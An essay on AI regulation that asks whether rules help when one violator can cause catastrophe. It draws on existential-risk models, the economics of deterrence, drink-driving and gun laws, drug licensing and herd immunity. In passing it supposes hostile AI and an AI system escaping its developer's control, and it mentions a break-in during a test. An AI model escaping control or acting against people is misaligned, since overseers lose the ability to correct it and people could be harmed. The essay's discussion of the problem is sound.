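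Bostrom recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies relative to those that protect against them. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters. For example, it is better to have good systems for detecting disease outbreaks before anyone can easily design a pathogen. But having more time doesn't guarantee that people will build the protections. Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products do to others.

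Delaying a catastrophe has some value even if nothing improves later. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a ten-year delay gives about eight billion people up to ten more years of life. But the effect of a delay can be small in models that measure other benefits. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the dangers it may create, compares a dangerous era that starts next year with one that starts in 15 years. Using superforecasters' estimates of the danger, it finds essentially no difference in the return on science. Under a more pessimistic estimate, the earlier start lowers the return by about 5 percent.

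### The time of perils

Philosophers have argued over whether the hazard is likely to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they become able to destroy themselves before they are wise enough not to. The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through this period. Existential risk means the risk of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

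The philosopher Toby Ord defends a version of this idea in *The Precipice*. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord put the existential risk for this century at about one in six, including about one in ten from AI. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord concludes that the dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries, because people will either bring the risk down or fail.

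Ord calls zero risk an impossible target in a passage quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people cut the risk by a tenth every century, from 1 percent to 0.9 and then 0.81, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be above 90 percent. Ord compares this to a fixed budget of risk that has to last for the whole future. The post adds that a small enough constant risk would also be tolerable if the future were finite. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

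David Thorstad, also a philosopher, doubts that the risk will fall in this way. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only the value of four centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, so even removing it entirely adds just one century's value, because the later risks remain. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would add only five-ninths of a century's value.

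The result changes if a safe period follows. Suppose the dangerous period lasts *T* centuries and the future after it is worth *V*. Reducing this century's risk by *f* has an additional value of *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*T*−1)*V* because it improves the chance of reaching safety. With a 20 percent risk per century during the dangerous period and 0.1 percent afterwards, a 10 percent reduction now is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

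Thorstad then examines three reasons for expecting a short dangerous period and finds them all weak. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser rarely explain how this would reduce the risk so much so soon. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety, but the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most of the feared risk comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but in the near future it would do little against an engineered disease or a hostile AI.

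Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one authority in charge of managing the risks. That is a large omission here, because many people who expect the danger to pass expect AI to end it. In an online discussion, Thorstad also granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils can make reducing the risk enormously valuable again.

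AI regulation can be worthwhile even if the value of reducing risk isn't enormous. Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than problems such as poverty. But even in his simplest model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human civilisation, which would justify employing many inspectors. In the worked example, keeping the regime forever at a constant hazard adds about nine years on average. How much people should give up for this depends partly on how averse they are to risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit, with a fairly ordinary aversion to risk, would accept very little danger of extinction, however much AI sped up economic growth.

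### Why halving the number of attackers may do little

Bostrom is more pessimistic about partial measures. He argues that halving the apocalyptic residual, the few people who want mass destruction, would plausibly reduce the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy by only 5 or 10 percent. In the worked example, by contrast, halving the number of actors from 100 to 50 cuts the yearly risk from 63 percent to about 39 percent.

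Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require to devastate civilisation. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to the residual, the people who would do this if they could. One in a million would be about 8,000 people today. Halving that number helps only if the attack requires between 4,000 and 8,000 people. It would prevent the devastation if the attack takes 5,000 people with bombs, but would achieve nothing if one attacker with a pathogen is enough.

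Bostrom suggests treating the number of attackers required as about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. If *D* of these ranges are plausible, each has a probability of 1/*D*. Halving the number of attackers covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a range, so it removes 0.3/*D* of the probability. That is 10 percent if *D* is 3 and 5 percent if *D* is 6, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

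Cutting the number of attackers a hundredfold is two tenfold steps, so it removes 2/*D*, which is 67 percent if *D* is 3 and 33 percent if *D* is 6. In general, dividing the number of attackers by *c* removes (log₁₀ *c*)/*D*, as long as both the old and new numbers lie within the range.

A regime can keep the means for an act out of most people's reach, an approach known as denial, even though nobody knows how to make people's motives a hundred times less dangerous. If only one person in a hundred had access to the dangerous technology, and access were unrelated to motive, about 80 of the 8,000 would have it. Denial may be easiest when a technology is new. Bostrom notes that a dangerous biological technique might at first require special equipment and training, in which case laboratories could reduce the risk considerably by screening the people they hire. That could give governments a few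 years to prepare before the technique became easy.

Denial isn't enough if a catastrophe takes only one attacker, because 80 attackers would still be far too many. The regime would have to bring the expected number well below one. The assumption of equal probabilities only reflects ignorance about how many successful attacks a catastrophe would take. Someone with good evidence that most dangerous technologies would require hundreds should expect more from halving, and someone who mainly fears a single pathogen should expect less.

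### Shared obstacles and unequal actors

The basic formula also assumes that the actors are independent, but the same obstacle may stop all of them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a certain attack is impossible for everyone, and otherwise each of 100 actors has a 2 percent chance of succeeding per year. The average chance per actor is still 1 percent, but the risk in the first year is 43 percent instead of 63. Over ten years the total risk levels off near 50 percent, because in half the cases the attack is impossible. So a constant hazard makes catastrophe eventually certain only if we know that the hazard is real.

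Actors can also influence each other. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would give other people the idea. For attacks of limited size, preventing the first may therefore prevent several others, and the simple formula understates the rule's effect.

A few actors may be much more dangerous than the rest, but this matters little for the total risk when all the chances are small. Sotos counts someone with three times the usual chance as three people, and a hostile AI with a 5 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation as 50,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million chance. But a single capable actor who is certain to act makes the yearly risk 100 percent, no matter how careful the others are.

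Differences in risk between actors become a serious problem for regulation if the rules mostly remove the careful ones. Suppose 90 of the 100 actors are careful and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while the other ten are reckless and each has a 9.1 percent chance. The average is again 1 percent, and the yearly risk is about 65 percent. A rule that only the careful actors obey could remove all 90 of them and still leave a risk of about 61 percent. Removing the ten reckless actors instead would lower it to about 9 percent. A regulator who measured success by how many actors had given up the dangerous activity would rate the first rule nine times as successful as the second.

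A rule can even raise the risk if reckless actors replace careful ones. Bostrom warns that caution by the first developer of a risky technology may achieve little if "an onrush of incautious actors" follows. In the worked example, the regime removes 80 actors and makes the remaining 20 more careful. If those 20 are instead the more reckless ones, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is 33 percent rather than 9.5 percent. That is still about half the original risk, but the case for the regime is much weaker.

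This selection effect is strongest for rules that rely on each person's willingness to obey. It is weaker when the regime controls something that reckless people need and can't make, such as made-to-order DNA or the unreleased weights of a frontier model. Such a rule can work without the would-be attacker's consent, as long as the supplier follows it.

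## The comparison with crime

People break the laws against murder every day, and hardly anyone concludes that those laws are useless. Their purpose is to make murder rarer, so the fair test is how many more people would be murdered without them. The argument that regulation fails because a single actor can break any rule would also count against every criminal law, unless dangerous AI differs from murder in some way that matters.

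### How criminal law lowers a rate

In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, leaving Denmark with almost no law enforcement. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reports that crime rose immediately. Robbery, which visible policing strongly discourages, rose sharply, while fraud changed less. The occupation complicates the evidence, but the rise suggests that enforcement had been preventing many crimes, even though it had never prevented all of them.

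Enforcement works partly through deterrence, which means preventing an act by making people expect punishment for it. Imprisonment also prevents crimes directly, because a burglar in prison can't break into houses. But imprisonment does little to reform people. Nagin and two colleagues found that, compared with punishments such as probation, prison either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

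Social norms also deter some crime. Someone who is arrested may lose friends, a job and their reputation, and Nagin thinks these losses may be far worse than the official penalty. They also depend more on getting caught than on the length of the sentence.

### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker put deterrence into mathematical form in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, *p* the chance of conviction and *f* the penalty, with *Y* and *f* both in money. The offender's expected utility is then

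*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*)

where *U* is the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected gain is simply *Y* − *pf*, and *pf* is the expected penalty. If a fraud brings in $10,000 and carries a 5 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the fraud pays. Doubling either the chance or the penalty would wipe out the expected gain.

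Becker then asked how much enforcement a society should want. The total loss from crime is

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*

where *O* is the number of offences, *D* the net damage they do, *C* the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and *bpfO* the cost of punishing them. (The factor *b* is about zero for fines, which merely transfer money, and above one for prison.) A government could push *O* down almost as far as it liked by making conviction nearly certain and penalties larger than any gain. But police, courts and prisons cost money, and at some point preventing one more offence costs more than the offence does. The efficient number of offences is therefore usually above zero.

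Suppose a city has 100 burglaries a year, each doing $10,000 of harm, and a police officer costs $100,000 a year. The first extra officer prevents 30 burglaries, the second 15 and the third 7. The third would save only $70,000, so the city should hire two and accept the remaining 55 burglaries. If each burglary did $1 million of harm, the third officer would save $7 million and the city should hire many more. By the same reasoning, a catastrophic AI incident justifies far more spending on prevention than a burglary does, but it doesn't necessarily justify spending whatever it takes to remove all the risk.

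### Certainty and severity

Becker noticed that offenders seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, which in the model means they like taking risks. If they cared only about the product *pf*, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few people and fine them enormously. Becker also allowed for juries that refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

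Later research mostly supports the emphasis on certainty. Nagin describes a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences. Researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, did have an effect. Arrests were about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one. But the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

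The results for policing are better. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. When researchers randomly chose some of these "hot spots" and roughly doubled the patrols there, crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent. Reviews of similar experiments found no sign that much of the crime had moved nearby. In Denmark, collecting DNA from people charged with felonies cut their later rate of conviction by 42 percent, according to Washington Monthly's *Where Left and Right Both Go Wrong on Criminal Justice* (2026).

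Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught is what deters crime, but cautions that the evidence covers little else. It doesn't show, for instance, that mandatory prison after arrest deters anyone. Severity still matters, because in one experiment people paid their overdue court fines when they faced a short but nearly certain jail term, so the consequence had to be unpleasant as well as likely. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that most research misses how the certainty, severity and speed of punishment interact.

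For AI, this suggests that inspectors who are likely to notice a breach would do more good than a very large fine that companies don't expect to pay. The inference is a little shaky because most of the evidence is about individuals and street crime. A company with a legal department may be more like Becker's calculating offender, in which case the size of the fine would matter more.

### Utah's drink-driving limit

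Two laws show how hard it can be to measure what a rule has prevented. Both are blunt rules, which apply one simple test, such as a ban or a numerical threshold, without weighing each case.

On December 30, 2018, Utah became the first US state to lower its blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 grams per decilitre. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) compared 2019 with 2016, the last full year before the law passed. Fatal crashes fell from 259 to 225. The rate per mile driven fell by 19.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent in the rest of the country. In a state survey, about 22 percent of drinkers said they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging transport before going out. The police did not make many more arrests for drunk driving, and alcohol sales continued to grow.

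The evaluation also found improvements in the 21 months between when the law passed and when it took effect. Publicity could explain this, since more than a quarter of drinkers surveyed in 2018 thought the new limit already applied. A change in Utah unrelated to the law could also explain it.

The later figures are much less encouraging. Alcohol-related deaths fell from 48 in 2018 to 27 in 2019, but rose to 67 in 2022, the highest in the 12 years that KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country* examined. State officials blame the pandemic, during which dangerous driving increased across the country. Deaths fell to 47 in 2023, according to the state's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024).

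A good comparison has to allow for such national trends. Kaigang Li and colleagues compared counties in Utah with counties in six neighbouring states, in a study Elsevier summarises in *Utah's Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities* (2026). Alcohol-related deaths fell more in Utah, while other road deaths showed no such difference, as one would expect if the law caused the fall. The data ran from 2013 to 2023, but the difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in Utah with the change in its neighbours, used only crashes from 2016 and 2019, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

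Portillo, Sugiarto and Willardsen (2024), in *Drink…Then Drive Away*, also compared Utah with neighbouring states, but found only a temporary fall in accidents, mostly those that damaged just property, and no matching fall in insurance claims. They suspect that drivers stopped reporting minor crashes. Ramasco (2025), in *Not a Sip*, found no sizable reduction in deaths after governments adopted zero-tolerance limits, so a stricter limit doesn't always save more lives. Utah's law probably saved lives in its first year, but it is less clear whether it still does.

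### Australia's gun law

In April 1996 a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the Australian government announced gun controls, including restrictions on automatic and semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns. Owners surrendered about 660,000 newly restricted guns in the buyback that followed, according to *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020).

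*No massacres and an accelerating decline in overall gun deaths* (The Conversation, 2016) reports that Australia had 13 massacres with at least five victims each in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the next 20. At the old rate, about 14 would have been expected in those 20 years, and if massacres happened independently, the chance of none would have been less than one in a million. So the rate almost certainly fell. This calculation doesn't show why, and it overstates the confidence if one massacre tends to inspire others, because massacres would then come in clusters with long gaps between them.

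The argument about other gun deaths is harder to settle because they were already falling. The Federalist's *There's No Evidence Australia's Strict Gun Control Laws Are Effective* (2025) points out that anything in steady decline has a lower average after any date than before it, whether or not a law passed on that date. That is a good objection to before-and-after averages, but *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* (2006) avoids this problem by comparing the speed of the decline, which at least doubled after the reforms for both firearm suicides and firearm homicides. The change for homicides could easily be chance, however (*p* = 0.15). *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* looked for breaks in the trend without assuming when they happened, and found no large effect.

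In *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the studies and found the strongest evidence for reductions in firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. That seems about right, though mass shootings are too rare to provide much statistical evidence.

The law didn't end mass shootings. In 2002 a student at Monash University in Melbourne killed two people and wounded five with a legally bought handgun, and governments then tightened handgun rules. In 2018 a man shot six members of his family at Osmington in Western Australia. On December 14, 2025, two gunmen, one of whom held a gun licence, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Politicians soon proposed regular reviews of licences and limits on how many guns a person may own.

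Even with these attacks, massacres of five or more people have been much rarer since 1996 than before. The Monash and Bondi attacks are also weaker evidence that people ignore gun laws than they may seem. The attackers broke the law against murder, but at least some of their guns were legal, so the gun rules had gaps.

### Where the comparison weakens

The comparison with crime works well for AI harms that are limited in size and happen repeatedly, such as most cyberattacks, because preventing one reduces the total damage.

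Criminal law works less well against people whom punishment can't deter. Someone who expects to die in the attack, like some members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, has little reason to fear prison. Police can still arrest such people while they prepare, and suppliers can refuse to sell to them, but both require noticing them in time. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the US Justice Department's research agency, the NIJ, estimates that 2 to 5 percent of offenders commit at least half of all crimes. Researchers have tried to identify these offenders early in their criminal careers but haven't been able to.

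An overconfident developer is hard to deter for a different reason. Suppose a company faces a $50 billion penalty if its model causes a disaster. If the true chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected penalty is $500 million, but a company that believes the chance is 0.01 percent will expect a penalty of only $5 million. Drunk drivers make a similar mistake, as they rarely expect to crash. The law therefore punishes them for driving after too many drinks, which they can know they are doing, whether or not they crash. A rule that punished developers for skipping a safety test would work the same way.

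Authorities also learn from ordinary crime because there is so much of it. Minneapolis police could find the hot spots only because thousands of people had called the police. Even so, Utah's monthly counts of fatal crashes were too small for the evaluators' time-series analysis, and researchers still disagree about Australia despite decades of data. No one has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Regulators can study smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but those help only if large disasters have similar causes.

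### When paying afterwards isn't enough

Criminal law isn't the only way to make people pay for harm. Under liability law, victims can sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. The legal scholar Steven Shavell compared this with safety rules set in advance in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), and identified four considerations:

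1. Who knows more about the risk. If companies understand it better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
2. Whether those responsible could pay for all the harm. If not, liability makes them too careless.
3. Whether victims would sue at all. They may not know who harmed them, or the cause may be hard to prove.
4. How much each system costs to run.

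The second consideration, that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $500 million. The company would save money by skipping it. Raising the penalty to $2 trillion wouldn't help, since the company couldn't pay that either. A rule that requires the precaution in advance avoids this problem if an inspector can check whether the company has complied.

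The first consideration points the other way for AI, because developers know far more about their models than officials do, so a regulator might require an expensive precaution that does nothing. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that neither liability nor regulation alone gets the level of risk right, and that using both is generally better. With AI, rules could require precautions whose value officials can judge, while liability could give companies a reason to take others that officials hadn't thought of. This combination is weaker for the worst outcomes. After human extinction there would be no court and nobody to compensate, so only measures taken beforehand could help.

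### "Criminals ignore laws"

Opponents of gun control and drink-driving limits often say that such rules restrain only the law-abiding. R Street Institute's *Will Cutting the BAC Limit to .05 Really Make Our Roads Safer?* makes this argument about Utah's cut to 0.05, saying that the real problem is people who drink far beyond any legal limit. The arrest figures seem to support it. In 2024 the average drunk driver arrested in the state had a blood alcohol level of 0.15, three times the new limit, and only 6 percent of arrests involved levels between the new limit and the old one.

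Arrest figures, though, leave out people who took a taxi instead of driving after drinking. Nagin makes the same point about crime in general, noting that counting arrests per crime misses the crimes people decided not to commit. Utah's law also seemed to affect more than just cautious drinkers. In its first year, the share of drivers in crashes who had blood alcohol levels above 0.15 was about 22 percent lower than earlier trends predicted. The number of such crashes per mile driven also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

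Like rules on DNA suppliers, gun laws can work through law-abiding sellers, who won't sell a banned rifle to a buyer willing to break the law. A drink-driving law lets an officer take the keys, before anyone is hurt, from a driver who has ignored it.

Still, the objection is partly right, because a rule that only careful people obey can leave most of the danger in place, as in the example of careful and reckless actors. That is a reason to design rules around suppliers and early detection.

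### Acts and tools

Others accept that law works but want it to punish harmful acts and leave tools alone. Jennifer Huddleston, then policy counsel at NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argues this in RealClearPolicy's *AI Is a Tool, Not a Villain*. Governments ban hitting people with hammers but leave hammers legal, Huddleston writes. Laws against theft and discrimination still apply when a thief uses a computer or an employer uses an algorithm. Huddleston argues that rules on the tool would burden its many honest users and could delay benefits such as new medicines.

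This position is reasonable for the harms Huddleston discusses, mainly discrimination and harassment. Victims can complain, courts can order compensation, and the employer is still there to pay it. Leaving hammers unregulated is also fairly safe, because someone who attacks people with one can hurt only a few before others intervene.

Governments treat tools differently when one misuse can do much more damage. Australia restricted the rapid-fire guns that let one person kill dozens, but it let licensed owners keep many other kinds. Utah allows cars and alcohol but punishes drivers who combine them in a risky way, even if they get home safely. Shavell's reasoning supports both policies, since neither a mass murderer nor a drunk driver can compensate for a death afterwards. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is more like a rapid-fire gun than a hammer.

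The distinction between acts and tools also fails when an AI system escapes its developer's control, because no person then commits the harmful act. A law could only govern what people did earlier, when they built, tested and released the system, so a law against dangerous acts would have to regulate how people develop the tool.

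## The comparison with medicine

Governments already regulate how companies develop and test medicines before anyone buys them, and people who want similar rules for AI often point to drug licensing. Others compare regulation to medical treatment, which saves lives even though every patient eventually dies. A third comparison is with vaccination, which can stop an epidemic even if some people refuse the vaccine. These comparisons support different conclusions about a single violator, though people often conflate them, and only vaccination gives an exact figure for how many people have to comply.

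### Treatment

In 1947 British researchers began testing the antibiotic streptomycin on patients with severe tuberculosis. They chose at random who would get the drug and who would only rest in bed, the usual treatment at the time. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. About 15 of the 55 would probably have died without streptomycin, so the drug was useful even though four patients still died.

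Most of the benefit later disappeared. Within five years 32 of the treated patients had died, compared with 35 of the others, largely because the bacteria had become resistant. But doctors soon found that adding a second drug prevented most resistance, so a patient who survived a few more years on streptomycin might then get a better treatment. Regulation that only delays an AI catastrophe could be valuable for the same reason.

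Partly reducing the risk of a harm is worthwhile even when the harm is irreversible. A patient has only one life, but would still sensibly take a drug that cut the risk of dying from 27 percent to 7 percent.

The effect of AI regulation is harder to measure than the effect of streptomycin. The streptomycin researchers had a comparison group, but there is no second world without AI regulation to compare with this one.

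### Thalidomide and the drug licence

American drug law developed mostly in response to disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that in 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical relative of antifreeze and killed 107 people. Meadows (2006) explains in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* that a law passed the next year required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't act on an application in time, the drug automatically became legal to sell.

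Thalidomide was a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal released in the late 1950s. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, and that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before two doctors identified the cause in 1961.

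The United States mostly escaped the harm from thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician handling the application, refused to approve the drug because of reports of nerve damage and concern about its effects in pregnancy. It still harmed 17 babies in the country. *Orphans in the Market* describes how companies could then send unapproved drugs freely to qualified investigators, and the American distributor had supplied more than a thousand doctors. So the rules had a large gap, but they still prevented most of the harm the drug would have done if sold openly.

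Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill to control the drug industry and lower prices, but it lacked support until the thalidomide disaster. Congress passed a revised version in October 1962. The law required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, and barred them from selling it until the FDA had explicitly approved it. It also led to tighter control of experimental drugs.

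Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative but was unsafe. The 1938 law already covered safety. Ending automatic approval and controlling experimental supplies dealt more directly with the weaknesses the disaster had exposed.

People still sell medicines illegally. In two weeks in March 2026, police and other agencies in 90 countries and territories seized 6.42 million doses of unapproved and counterfeit drugs and arrested 269 people, according to INTERPOL's *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026). Legal drugs also reach people they weren't prescribed for. Vargesson reports new births of babies harmed by thalidomide in Brazil, where some leprosy patients share their pills with others. Licensing still works despite these breaches because an illegal seller can harm only their own customers,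 and doctors, pharmacies and insurers steer most patients towards approved drugs.

### Approving a harmful drug and refusing a useful one

A licensing body can err by approving a harmful drug or by refusing or delaying a useful one. Approving thalidomide for general use was a disaster, but a permanent worldwide ban would have hurt the people who now take it for leprosy and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors prescribe it to them through programmes that check patients aren't pregnant.

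Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Newspapers can name the people a bad drug kills, but those who die waiting for a good one are in what FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls "an invisible graveyard". An essay in Communications of the ACM that opposes precautionary rules for AI says that the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, caused up to 15,000 deaths. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a polemic against delay, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that the 1962 law greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. Peltzman's finding is a serious charge against the law, but disasters on the scale of thalidomide are so rare that a few years without one can't show whether the law prevented any.

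How cautious a regulator should be depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose a product has a chance *q* of being harmful. Approving it does harm *H* if it is harmful and brings benefit *B* if it isn't. On average, approval is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qH*, which means

*q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the regulator should approve anything less than 50 percent likely to be harmful. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1 percent, and if it is 9,999 times the benefit, the limit is one in 10,000.

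In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to clinical trials. Regulators usually accept a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Isakov and colleagues calculated that the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and too lax for prostate cancer drugs.

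The same would be true of a single standard for all AI. A model that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen justifies a very strict limit, but a translation app doesn't. Frontier models are hard to classify because the same model may be able to do both. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying such a model could slow progress across the economy, and that models often last only 10 to 15 months, while a drug can take 10 to 15 years to develop.

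The United States came close to this problem in June 2026. According to *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, the government had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few companies, but nobody knew what requirements a model had to meet to be allowed. The former staffer argues that without a standard, the answer to every developer would be no, but still considered the danger serious and thought the government was right to act.

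### Knowing what to test for

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). He argued that drug companies do around a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement.

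Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, doubts that the method carries over to AI. Howell points out in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) that a medicine mainly puts the people who take it at risk, and that earlier research gives testers some idea of a safe dose. AI developers may not know what their models can do, let alone what other people will build with them. Rules against the wrong dangers could block useful products while giving people a false sense of security.

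Some supporters of strict rules accept much of this. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that FDA-style testing suits particular applications, such as a tool for reading scans, better than the general models underneath them, because it may be impossible to list every possible harm of a general model in advance. *Certified Safe* says that two of the main obstacles to its own proposal are drawing up a complete list of requirements and finding reliable tests for each one.

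But drug testers didn't always know what to look for either. Vargesson notes that mice, the usual test animals in the 1950s, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, and that nobody had shown before the disaster that species could react so differently. Regulators changed the tests afterwards. The AI Now Institute adds that much of what people know about how drugs work comes from evidence that companies had to produce before selling them. A licensing body for AI could create knowledge in the same way, although it might have to learn from failures first.

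Drug testers still miss serious side effects. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)* reports that these have later come to light in about 10 percent of drugs allowed on the market in Europe and the United States. Trials are short and usually leave out pregnant women, children and the elderly. Regulators can tolerate that error rate because they can add a warning or withdraw the drug. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the same error rate would be much more dangerous for these models.

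A more modest approach is to test for the dangers people already fear. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would check frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. These checks would not cover unforeseen dangers, but they would still be useful if they covered the worst known ones.

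A licence to sell a model would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Drug law also covers the testing stage, and a company can't begin trials on humans until the FDA and an ethics board have reviewed its plans and its animal results. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes requiring developers to get permission before training any model above a certain size.

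### When partial compliance is enough

For an infectious disease, epidemiologists can calculate how many people need to be immune. They write *R*₀ for the number of people a typical infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If people mix at random and a share *v* of them are immune, each case infects *R*₀(1 − *v*) others on average. The disease declines when this number is below one, so the share of immune people has to exceed

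1 − 1/*R*₀

The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for each infection to lead to only one more. With an *R*₀ of 5, each case would infect five people if no one were immune. The threshold is therefore 80 percent, because four of those five people must be immune. If slightly more people are immune, the outbreak shrinks. With an *R*₀ of 15, typical of measles, the threshold is 93 percent.

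Fine, Eames and Heymann explain in *Herd Immunity* that if a vaccine prevents only a share *E* of transmission, the share of people who need the vaccine rises to (1 − 1/*R*₀)/*E*. When *E* is below 1 − 1/*R*₀, even vaccinating everyone isn't enough.

| *R*₀ | Share who must be immune | Coverage needed if the vaccine is 95% effective | Coverage needed if it is 85% effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 59% |
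| 5 | 80% | 84% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | impossible |
| 15 | 93% | 98% | impossible |

Above the herd immunity threshold, one person who refuses the vaccine can't start a large epidemic, because most of the people they meet are immune. Other people's compliance even protects the refuser. The single-violator argument assumes the opposite, that one violator can cause a catastrophe even if everyone else complies.

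It matters who refuses, though. Fine and colleagues imagine a high-risk group in which each case infects five other members, and a low-risk group of the same size in which each case infects one. Vaccinating 80 percent of the high-risk group, or just 40 percent of the population, is in theory enough to prevent outbreaks. But if everyone in the low-risk group and only 60 percent of the high-risk group are vaccinated, overall coverage is 80 percent and each high-risk case still infects two others. Real outbreaks happen for this reason in religious communities that refuse vaccines and mostly mix with one another. A rule that only careful AI developers obey fails in much the same way.

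High vaccination coverage can also cause vaccination to fall later. Once a disease becomes rare, each person gains less from the vaccine and may prefer to rely on other people being vaccinated. Fine and colleagues say that measles and whooping cough vaccination fell in several countries after media scares, when few people were catching either disease.
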